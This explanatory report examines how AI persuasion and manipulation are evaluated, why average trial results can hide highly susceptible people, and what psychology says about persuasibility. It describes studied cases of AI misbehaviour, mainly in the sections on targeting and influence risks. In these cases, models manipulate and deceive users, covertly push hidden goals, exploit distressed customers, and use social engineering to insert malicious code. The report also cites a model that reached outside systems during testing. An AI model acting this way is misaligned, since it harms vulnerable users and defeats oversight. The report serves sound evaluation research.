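# Testing AI influence on people who differ in susceptibility

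## How AI influence is measured, and on whom

Evaluations of AI influence test how far an AI system can change what people believe, do or feel. Companies run them on new models, academic groups run them as research, and governments have started to run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI systems, has a Human Influence team. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the team has run dozens of studies in two years, with more than 80,000 participants.

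Researchers measure AI influence partly because people have already reported harm from it. AISI points to state-linked operatives who used AI to build false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies, and to extremist groups that used AI to expand recruitment. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen adds reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, but concedes that researchers still understand the causal links poorly. Influence also contributes to risks that look purely technical. In summer 2026, a model in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests used social engineering to try to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

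### Persuasion, manipulation and a risky fund

A company that earns a commission on a high-risk fund could instruct its chatbot to steer customers towards it when they ask where to put their savings. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) created a laboratory version of this situation at Google DeepMind, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. British participants divided a hypothetical £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and the model argued for one of the two.

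*Persuasion* is any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. If a chatbot selling a high-risk fund discloses the commission, the fund's record and the chance of heavy losses, and the customer decides that the risk is worth taking, that is persuasion and there is little to object to. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, for example through deception or exploited fear. The chatbot manipulates the customer if it invents a midnight deadline or hints that all sensible people have already invested. These tactics, false urgency and social pressure, are among the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for in a model's replies, as are guilt, fear and false promises. The words alone don't always show whether a reply is manipulative, since "You could lose everything" appeals to fear but may also be good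 advice about a high-risk fund.

*Efficacy* is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the AI, compared with a control group. If customers who talk to the chatbot go from 40% of their money in the risky fund to 55%, while a control group that reads a leaflet goes from 40% to 45%, the efficacy is ten percentage points, the difference between the two increases. This comparison is easy to forget when a headline figure is large. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86% of participants followed the advice of Anthropic's model Claude, though only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a role in their decision. The 86% can't be read as efficacy without knowing what share of people would have made the same choice without advice.

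Efficacy also does not distinguish honest argument from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, since a participant who moved money may have responded to a sound point or to a scare. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. In Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success, so testers cannot rely on counting tactics instead of measuring their effects on people.

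*Susceptibility* is how much a given person changes in response to a given influence attempt. *Vulnerability* is the person's risk of harm, which depends on their susceptibility, their *exposure* (how often and for how long they encounter the influence) and what they stand to lose.

A person who moves a smaller share of their money can still be at greater risk of harm. Suppose a young engineer talks to the chatbot once and moves 30% of her £500 of spare cash into the risky fund. A retired teacher, who talks to the same chatbot every evening, moves only 5% of his £200,000 pension pot. Measured by the share moved, the engineer is six times as susceptible, but she has moved £150 while he has moved £10,000 and will hear the pitch again tomorrow. A test with one conversation and a small sum at stake would identify the engineer as the person to worry about.

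### Three ways of testing

The simplest tests need only the model's text. A tester asks the model to write a message that will frighten a pensioner into investing in a fund and records whether it refuses, or asks an ordinary question about savings and counts the manipulative cues in the answer. A person or a second language model grades the response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes safety evaluations in general in a similar way, as measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and summarizes them with the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" When applied to influence, that question omits the effect on the reader, so a reply full of false urgency gets the same bad grade whether a customer would empty his account because of it or dismiss it.

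A second language model can also play the customer. Testers call this model a simulated user, and the written description of the person it plays is its persona. The conversation can now run for many turns, so a tester can see whether a model that begins with sober facts about the fund ends with threats about missing out. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, evaluated ten models over 48,540 simulated conversations, built from demographically varied scenarios, with a language model as judge. Human experts reviewed a portion of the verdicts, and a majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. The ranking of the models changed with the age context of the scenario, which suggests that how a model treats one age group is an imperfect guide to how it treats another. These simulations can't show whether people of one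 age change their minds more readily than people of another, which would have to be tested on people.

Akbulut and colleagues raise this objection to both text scoring and simulation. They argue that manipulation is "dyadic", meaning it succeeds only if a human actually changes their view. A test with simulated users is therefore only as good as the simulation. There is some reason for caution here, because the model produced more manipulative cues in their synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real participants.

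The remaining option is to run experiments with people, usually randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to a conversation with the AI or to a control condition, then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference between them is an effect of the AI. AISI used this method to test 19 models on more than 700 political issues, in three experiments with over 76,000 participants. Trials on that scale cost far more than a run of automated conversations, and developers are unlikely to repeat one for every small model update.

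Gausen also lists red teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour from the model, and the analysis of chat logs after release. Logs come from real users with real money in funds, but they have no control group. According to Gausen, refusal benchmarks and simulated conversations are currently the most common influence tests because developers can run them regularly.

### Who asks for the tests

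The clearest demand to assess AI manipulation comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The code gives makers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter's drafters assumed that its obligations would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Every signatory must assess four specified risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and cyberattacks.

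The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. It covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs "by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", with particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. One teacher making a bad pension decision fits neither group, though a hundred thousand such teachers might count as a large population. The text does mention exploitation based on protected characteristics, a legal category that includes age.

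Vulnerable groups come up elsewhere in the Code, in a list of ways to gather background information. A signatory may, for instance, use interviews, surveys or community consultations to learn how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups". The design of the signatory's evaluations must then draw on whatever background information it has gathered. So a company that has consulted lonely or elderly users ought to let that shape its tests, but since the list consists of examples, a company can also skip that consultation and remain within the Code. The appendix on evaluations demands internal validity, external validity (whether a result carries over to the world outside the test) and reproducibility. It has no rule about who the participants in a human study should be. Its guidance on time is also telling: at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That's a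 minimum, and a comfortable one for automated tests, but a trial that follows people for a month would use up all of it before anyone had analysed the data. (The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities is a separate matter, and concerns how companies use AI rather than how they test it.)

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm without further safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a recently added level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, possibly causing severe harm. As of March 2026, the company still labelled this level exploratory. King also writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs,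 where users might be more susceptible. This concern is more about situations that could make any user susceptible than about differences between users.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the document in which the company tracks dangerous capabilities, graded persuasion and three other risk categories from "low" to "critical". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories and includes persuasion neither among them nor among its research categories, which cover possible severe risks that don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the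 research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), saw this as a shift away from persuasion as a core risk category and perhaps towards treating it as a matter for society and regulators.

None of the steps on OpenAI's list measures efficacy. A rule about how a model should behave addresses propensity, and a ban on campaign use limits who can use the model to persuade. The company may still run trials with people, but its tracked categories no longer include a persuasion grade that the results could change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework after a cybersecurity incident in which an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing. A company that signs the European Code must assess harmful manipulation even if its own framework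 leaves it out, and the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3 as an example of a model that the obligations cover.

### The people in the sample

In practice, whoever recruits the participants decides whose minds a model must change to count as dangerous, because neither the Code's evaluation rules nor the developers' categories specify this.

The manipulation results in Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (the document a developer publishes about a new model) come from the research programme that Akbulut and colleagues describe. The researchers recruited participants in the UK, the US and India through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Country is the only difference between participants that the main analysis examines. The researchers ran eight overall significance tests in each subject area, all concerning either the experimental condition or the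 country. They also asked participants about their AI literacy and trust in AI, but only after the conversation, when the chatbot might already have altered the answers.

Results from India differed from the British and American ones in most comparisons. Some of the difference may come from the materials, which the researchers adapted for each country, but it is still a reason not to assume that a result from one population holds in another.

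Crowd workers are convenient to study but probably not the group of most concern. They are online, used to following instructions on a screen, and well enough to work. People in crisis and people with dementia are unlikely to sign up in any number. A panel of ten thousand will still include some people who are old, lonely or averse to thinking hard about investments, but an overall result averages their answers with everyone else's, so it can't show whether they were influenced more.

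By AISI's own reasoning, this looks like a real gap. Gausen argues that testers can't find influence in a model's output alone, unlike, say, coding ability. Influence depends on the user, since people differ in susceptibility and prior beliefs. It also depends on the length of contact, since it can build up over repeated conversations, as it might for the teacher who talks to the chatbot every evening. How a company deploys a system affects how severe the influence is, so a pitch for a risky fund may do more damage inside a banking app than in a game. Gausen concludes that randomised trials with people are the gold standard.

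This is a convincing case against relying on text scores. But if users differ as much as the argument supposes, a trial's result depends on who enrolled, and even a gold-standard trial of volunteers gives a precise answer only about people who volunteer. AISI has taken the point about length seriously. In a month-long trial with 3,500 people, its researchers varied how much contact participants had with the AI. The talk describes no comparable attempt to vary the kind of person, and gives no figure for how much people differ.

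The rest of this report considers whether evaluators should test AI influence on people who differ in age, thinking style and loneliness, and if so, whether those people should be real or can be played by language models. Such a test would be a kind of stress test, an evaluation that deliberately includes the people or conditions under which harm is most likely. Much depends on whether susceptibility varies enough, and predictably enough, for a tester to know in advance whom to recruit. If it doesn't, an ordinary panel will do, and seeking out lonely or elderly participants adds expense and ethical problems for very little information.

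## Why an average result can hide the people most affected

A retired teacher talks to an investment chatbot every evening and puts some share of his savings in its risky fund. His *individual effect*, which measures his susceptibility, is the difference between that share and the share he would have put there without the chatbot. No experiment can observe this difference directly, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Asking him before and after the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because his answer may also change if the markets fell that afternoon or he misread the question the first time. He also can't start over in the control group, because he has already heard the pitch.

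Averages get round this. The *average effect* is the mean of everyone's individual effects, and a randomised trial can estimate it without knowing any of them, because the control group shows what the treated group would have done. A *subgroup effect* is the same mean within one group of people, such as those over 65. A characteristic that makes the effect larger or smaller is a *moderator*, as age would be if the over-65s moved further than everyone else. Finally, a *tail measure* is the mean among the most affected few per cent, whoever they turn out to be. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, formally defines the individual, average and subgroup effects and the tail measure. (Kallus is concerned with policies that harm a minority and so looks at the people with the lowest effects. For influence, the worrying end is the top.)

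A safety tester would most like to know the tail measure, but trial data don't determine it. If savers who talked to the chatbot and savers who didn't gave the same spread of answers, the chatbot may have moved nobody, or it may have moved many people up and just as many down. In a bell-curve example from Kallus, the most affected tenth could have moved by about two and a half standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) while the two groups looked identical. Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem. If a pitch raises the share of customers who buy the fund from 40% to 45%, it may have won over 5% and put nobody off, or won over 30% and put off 25%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that for such outcomes the tail measure depends only on the average effect and the share of people harmed, but a trial generally gives just a range for the share harmed.

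Subgroup results can give a minimum for the effect on the most affected people. Kallus proves that the average effect on these people is at least as large as the average effect on any equally large group a tester can pick out using measured characteristics. So if lonely people make up a tenth of the population and the chatbot moves them by 6 points on average, the most affected tenth must move by at least 6 points on average. But finding no difference between lonely people and everyone else doesn't show that the chatbot affects everyone equally, because the tester may have sorted people by the wrong characteristic.

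### Two people in a hundred

Suppose the chatbot leads 98% of customers to each put 1 percentage point more of their savings into the risky fund than they otherwise would, and leads the other 2% to put in 10 points more. The average effect is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 points. If the highly susceptible 2% responded like everyone else, the average would be 1.00.

People's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 20 points, and a tester recruits 1,000 people at random, with 500 in each *arm* of the trial (one talks to the chatbot, the other is the control). The standard error, roughly how far an estimate typically misses the truth by chance, is √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or about 1.3 points. With this trial, the tester can't reliably distinguish an average of 1.18 from zero, let alone from 1.00.

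About 20 of the 1,000 participants will be highly susceptible, or about 10 per arm. Even if the tester knew who they were, the standard error of their subgroup effect would be √(20²/10 + 20²/10), or 8.9 points. The tester therefore can't distinguish the chatbot's effect on these people from zero, even though it moves them ten times as far as anyone else.

The remedy is *oversampling*, recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population. With 100 highly susceptible people per arm, the standard error falls to √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or 2.8, which makes an effect of 10 easy to detect. A random sample would need 10,000 people to include that many. Oversampling distorts the overall average, because a fifth of the participants now come from a group that makes up a fiftieth of the population, but the tester can correct for this by weighting each group by its true share. The standard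 error of the overall average rises only slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.4.

This assumes that the tester can identify highly susceptible people in advance. Suppose a screening questionnaire selects 200 people, but only one in five is highly susceptible. If the effect is 10 points for those people and 1 point for the rest, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points, which is no larger than its standard error.

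| Trial of 1,000 people | Effect in the group of interest | Standard error | Typical 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 20 highly susceptible | 10 | 8.9 | −7.5 to 27.5 |
| Oversample of 200, all highly susceptible | 10 | 2.8 | 4.5 to 15.5 |
| Oversample of 200, 40 highly susceptible | 2.8 | 2.8 | −2.7 to 8.3 |

Recruiting particular kinds of people therefore makes sense only if testers have a characteristic that predicts susceptibility fairly well. Without one, a tester pays for oversampling but gets an ordinary sample. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. AISI's three experiments with over 76,000 participants would have included about 1,500 people from a group of this size, if its members joined at the same rate as anyone else, but nobody could identify them in the data unless the researchers had measured the right characteristic.

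### Sixteen times the sample

Testers often want to know whether an AI influences one group more than another, such as older people more than younger ones. Statisticians call that difference an *interaction*, and it is much harder to detect than an average effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) derives that factor.

Suppose a trial has N participants, half in each arm, and their answers have standard deviation σ. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. If half the participants in each arm are old and half are young, the interaction (the effect among the old minus the effect among the young) involves four means, each from N/4 people. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect.

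Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when a treatment moves one group by 25 and the other by 15. With half the signal and twice the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large. Noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

Suppose the investment chatbot moves people by 4 points on average, 5 if they are old and 3 if they are young, with the same standard deviation of 20. A trial needs 784 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect. It needs 12,544 to have the same chance of detecting the difference in effect between the two age groups.

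A tester who looks for the age difference among the original 784 has about a 10% chance of finding it. In so small a trial, only an unusually large estimate can reach statistical significance. In Gelman's simulation, the estimates that did were on average more than three times the true value. Here, a real gap of 2 points would be published as a gap of nearly 7, and the next team would plan its trial around that inflated figure.

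The factor of 16 changes with the size of the interaction relative to the average effect. If the effect is 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the interaction is as large as the average and the factor is 4. If the effect is 40 in one group and zero in the other, detecting the interaction takes the same sample as detecting the average effect. Each halving of the interaction quadruples the required sample. In a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, it rises from 664 participants to 2,656 to 10,624. Testers who expect AI to influence old people somewhat more than young people therefore need very large trials. If they instead expect it to badly mislead a few people and not affect most, the interaction they are looking for is large, and the difficulty is finding enough of those few people.

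### Blurred traits and lucky finds

Testers can look up a participant's age, but they have to measure loneliness or thinking style with a questionnaire, which misclassifies some people. Suppose the chatbot moves lonely people by 5 points and others by 3, each group makes up half the sample, and the questionnaire puts one person in five in the wrong group. The group labeled lonely then moves by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 points and the other by 3.4. The measured gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, even though people react the same way as before, and the sample needed to detect it rises from 12,544 to about 35,000.

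A reader's comment under Gelman's post raises the same problem about the treatment. Some participants skim, or ignore the chatbot and click through, but experimenters assume that everyone in the treatment group received the full treatment. An interaction combines a trait with a treatment, so errors in both make it harder to estimate. The commenter therefore considers even 16 too optimistic.

Testing many traits creates the opposite problem, which is false findings. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a trait that makes no difference has a 5% chance of appearing to make one. With 20 such traits and independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suppose instead that four of the 20 traits are moderators and the trial has Gelman's 10% chance of detecting each one. The tester should expect 0.4 true findings and 0.8 false ones, so a reported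 moderator is more likely to be false than real. Gelman describes how researchers whose main result fails can search for an interaction to save it, and mentions a claimed effect of fat arms on men's political attitudes that depended on their parents' social status.

Tests should still include vulnerable people, but researchers should name one or two traits before collecting any data and recruit for them, instead of searching an ordinary trial for differences afterwards.

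### A model that learned whom to target

So far the chatbot has made the same pitch to every customer, however susceptible they are. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can also lead a model to treat susceptible users differently.

The researchers wanted to know what happens when a developer trains a model to earn a thumbs-up from its users. Such ratings cost nothing to collect, and pleasing users is good for business, but some people will give a high rating to a reply that is bad for them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and received their ratings, and the researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated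 ones and fewer like the worst-rated. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also supplied the ratings, except in one setting where it was too unrealistic and the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, about 128,000 of them.

There were four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described an urge, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it.
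- **Booking.** The model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted it.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions and rewarded agreement.

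When every simulated user gave ratings of this kind, the model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged violence and drug use, told customers that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

Therapy users are unlikely to all reward harmful advice, so the researchers repeated that setting with a mixture of users. They called users who could be won over by harmful replies "gameable". Background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, and the rest, who rewarded sound advice, as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the two groups differed in other ways, so the notes didn't have to call anyone gullible.

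Public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) mostly failed to pick up the harmful training. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than it had before training. Countermeasures did not reliably help. Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the false confirmations in the booking setting, but the model learned to talk customers out of their trips instead, which is harder to notice.

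In the experiment, language models instructed by the researchers stood in for real users and decided which replies deserved a good rating, so it can't show how many people would reward harmful advice. Simulated users may also respond differently from real people. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that a tiny minority of gameable users is enough. That is a fair defence, since few people would deny that such a minority exists. It is less clear how easily a model could recognise them in practice. The experiment gave the model a short written background describing each user's character, whereas a real user may reveal little. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable. The same harms did emerge in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

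An evaluation that samples only typical users would pass the therapy model. If a tester draws 50 users at random from the same population, there is a 36% chance that none of them is gameable. If one is, the model's behaviour with that user shows up as a 2% failure rate, which is easy to dismiss as chance. If the tester's users are all sensible and independent by design, running more conversations will not expose the problem.

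In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, reinforced their negative emotions and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes helped to weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated evaluations generally looked good, as did the aggregate results of a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The company does not report that the model targeted particular users, but the average looked good partly because users liked the replies that should have worried the testers.

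Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* that newer models can exploit a user's situation without special training. They set up 15 models as customer-service assistants, recorded which of two options each one recommended, and then added a hidden instruction to push the other option. One airline customer, for instance, had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now", and the researchers counted how often a reply used that sentence to persuade the customer.

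Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money worries. Among the nine open models, an instruction to push an option raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money worries than for those without, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Two OpenAI models showed no such targeting, and one of them, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly pushed the hidden goal. Nobody measured whether customers would have chosen the option the models pushed.

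Testers should be modest about guessing which traits matter, given the results for the other two. Customers with nobody to talk things over with were no more likely to get an exploitative reply than customers with family and friends, and customers who admitted to knowing little were slightly less likely to get one than those who claimed some knowledge. A tester who expected isolation to be the dangerous trait and tested only for that would have cleared models that readily exploited a customer's money troubles.

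### The case that everyone moves together

Political persuasion research provides the best evidence that special tests for subgroups are unnecessary. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*, based on many survey experiments, that different groups respond to information in the same direction and by about the same amount. Old and young people may start with very different opinions about immigration, but an argument for more of it moves both groups a little towards more. The same goes for men and women, Democrats and Republicans, and people with more and less education. The effects of an opinion piece or a video are small, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and about a third to a half of that remains after ten days.

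Coppock separates a strong version of this claim from a weak one. The strong version is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock concedes is false. The weak version is that information doesn't *backfire*, meaning it doesn't push some people away from the conclusion it supports. The evidence for the weak version is very good. None of the experiments in the book found a backfire effect, and neither did work by Porter and Wood, cited by Coppock, that tested more than fifty corrections of false claims.

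A message can move groups in the same direction but by different amounts. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby gave people an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, then asked for their opinion of the idea on a seven-point scale. Among participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among policy professionals the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock calls these differences mild, and all four groups moved in the same direction. But the Mechanical Turk Republicans moved about twice as far as the Democrats, and the gap of 0.59 is more than twice its standard error of 0.25. That difference hardly matters if the question is whether arguing with opponents is futile, but a safety tester would want to know if a chatbot moved one group twice as far as another.

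Groups can also have similar averages even if a few people are moved dangerously far. In the earlier example, the chatbot moves 98% of people by 1 point and 2% by 10. If the highly susceptible people are spread evenly across age groups, old and young people both move by an average of 1.18 points. Even if all of them are in the older half of the population, the averages are 1.36 points for the older half and 1.00 for the younger. Coppock's comparisons of broad groups could easily miss such a gap, and they weren't designed to find one.

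In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, five political scientists discuss what else Coppock's book leaves open. Druckman notes that theories of persuasion predict different effects depending on people's ability and motivation to think about a message, including traits such as need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). Coppock examined neither ability nor motivation. Druckman also asks how common general messages still are now that communicators can target them, and whether effects might vary more by context and dose than by person. Sides points out that survey experiments make people read the message, while people outside the experiment don't have to.

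An AI system can talk with someone for an hour, respond to each objection, tailor its arguments to the person and make things up. An article can't do most of that. Coppock's experiments used fixed messages, so their results apply best to an AI that delivers a single honest argument about policy, and much less to long, adaptive or deceptive conversations. If a model gives gullible users different advice, as the therapy chatbot did, people who would respond identically to any given message could still be affected very differently.

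One recent trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), included more of these conditions. An AI assistant covertly argued its assigned side on topics such as universal basic income when participants' conversations gave it an opening. The average effect was small. It was larger among the people who had used the platform most before the persuasion began, which would fit the idea that exposure matters, and among people with moderate experience of AI. Most differences between subgroups were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The result is reassuring about the average effect but is weaker evidence that everyone responds alike, because a trial with an average effect this small will usually fail to detect subgroup differences even if they are real.

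### Who answers on an online panel

Google DeepMind's manipulation trials and Coppock's flat-tax experiment both recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, which differ greatly in quality. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research. Its checks flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants as using language models to answer, compared with 8% on Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also shared closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. The samples had only 49 and 50 people, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

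If an AI fills in the answers in a trial of AI influence, the trial measures one model's effect on another. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens on Prolific. The study matched chat histories shared by 408 workers who used ChatGPT every week to records of 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1.00% of the submissions, and the rate showed no detectable rise over the period.

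The estimate leaves out help from other AI services, which most of these workers also used, so the true rate may be higher. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average participant does, so the true rate could also be lower. Either way, a contamination rate near 1% will change an average only slightly. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of submissions reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations.

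AI-assisted submissions can distort the results of small groups more easily. In the data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and two or three such people among 20 highly susceptible participants can change the result. Payment rules won't keep them away, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were made under instructions explicitly banning AI. More than half of the assisted submissions involved questions about the participant's own attitudes, preferences or judgements, which influence trials measure. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, so it would miss an AI-assisted rating on a scale.

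Even honest participants are an unusual group. Those 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 paid studies each, so they had probably encountered many of the tricks researchers use. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented compared with the platform's active members. About 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly, so people who seldom use a chatbot were in the minority. The researchers also compared their sample with Prolific's membership on age, sex, education, employment and several other characteristics, and found mostly modest differences. But a sample can match the membership on all of these and still contain too few lonely people, and the members themselves chose to join.

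When researchers recruit for a rare trait, even a low rate of false claims can leave many recruits without it. If 2% of a panel have the trait and 1% of the rest wrongly claim it, out of carelessness or to qualify for a study, about a third of the recruits won't have it. The pool of eligible people is also small. Prolific had 53,504 active workers in the UK when Sehgal and colleagues ran their survey, so about 1,070 of them would have a trait that affects 2%. A trial with 100 such people in each of two arms would need nearly a fifth of them, and a developer that ran a new trial for each model release would soon have to reuse participants.

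## What persuasion research found about personality and thinking style

Oversampling helps only if testers can tell in advance who is likely to be highly susceptible. Since the 1950s, when Carl Hovland and Irving Janis studied attitude change at Yale University, psychologists have been looking for a trait that predicts this. Hovland and Janis suspected that some people are easier to persuade than others, whatever the subject and whoever is speaking. They called this "general persuasibility" in their book *Personality and Persuasibility*.

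Its opening chapter, *An Overview of Persuasibility Research* by Janis and Hovland (1959), sets out the ambitious goal of finding formulas that predict, with little error, how far any person will respond to any message. Each formula would cover one class of messages, such as those from experts, and would be a weighted sum of a person's traits. A trait with a sizable weight in every formula would be "unbound" and would amount to general persuasibility, while a trait that mattered only for some messages would be "bound" to them. For instance, a customer who dreads poverty might respond to an investment chatbot's warnings about missing out, but not to its flattery.

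In several early studies, Janis found that people with low self-esteem or social anxiety were easier to persuade, presumably because they feared disapproval. But many of the traits that Janis and Hovland reviewed looked bound to particular conditions. In one study, students who gave in more to authority figures than to their peers tended to be more self-confident, which counts against the idea that a lack of confidence makes people persuadable in general. In another, the order in which information arrived affected people with little need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) but not people with a lot of it. Janis and Hovland also warned that a trait could look unbound only because researchers had tested it on one-way mass media, and might then fail to predict anything in a two-way conversation. The same concern applies to using this research to predict how chatbots influence people.

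By the 1970s, many psychologists had lost faith in simple rules about who changes their mind. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) report in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that nearly every variable researchers had studied by then increased persuasion in some situations, reduced it in others and made no difference in the rest. Even expert speakers were sometimes less persuasive than other speakers. Some researchers also doubted that attitudes predict behaviour, which made studying attitude change seem less worthwhile. In 1977, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif complained of a "scanty yield" from an otherwise thriving field.

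Researchers still study whether some people are easier to persuade in general, but they mostly treat this as one influence among several. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023), in *A Persuadable Type?*, point out that responses to political persuasion depend on party identification and ideology as well as psychological factors. In Janis and Hovland's terms, party identification and ideology are bound to the topic. For example, a committed socialist may be hard to persuade about tax but easy to persuade about where to put her savings.

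### Receiving a message and yielding to it

In the late 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed a reason why the same trait could help persuasion in one study and hinder it in the next. A message has to get through two stages. The person must receive it, which means paying attention and understanding it, and must then yield to it. Chaiken (1980) notes that much persuasion research shared this assumption, so that a characteristic of the audience affects opinion change only through reception or yielding. The probability of influence is the product of the two:

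P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

Some traits raise one factor while lowering the other. Knowing a lot about finance, for example, helps a customer follow a technical pitch for a risky fund, but also helps them see what is wrong with it. A customer who knows nothing about finance would believe the pitch if they could follow it, but they can't.

Suppose t is a person's financial knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. For a technical pitch, let reception equal t and yielding equal 1 − t. The probability of influence is then t × (1 − t), which peaks at 0.25 when t = 0.5. Customers with moderate knowledge are the most susceptible because they know enough to follow the pitch but not enough to recognize its flaws.

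If the chatbot instead makes a pitch that almost anyone can follow, such as "everyone is buying this fund", reception rises to 0.8 + 0.2t, so even someone who knows nothing has an 80% chance of taking it in. The probability of influence becomes (0.8 + 0.2t) × (1 − t), which falls steadily as knowledge rises, so the customers who know least are now the most susceptible.

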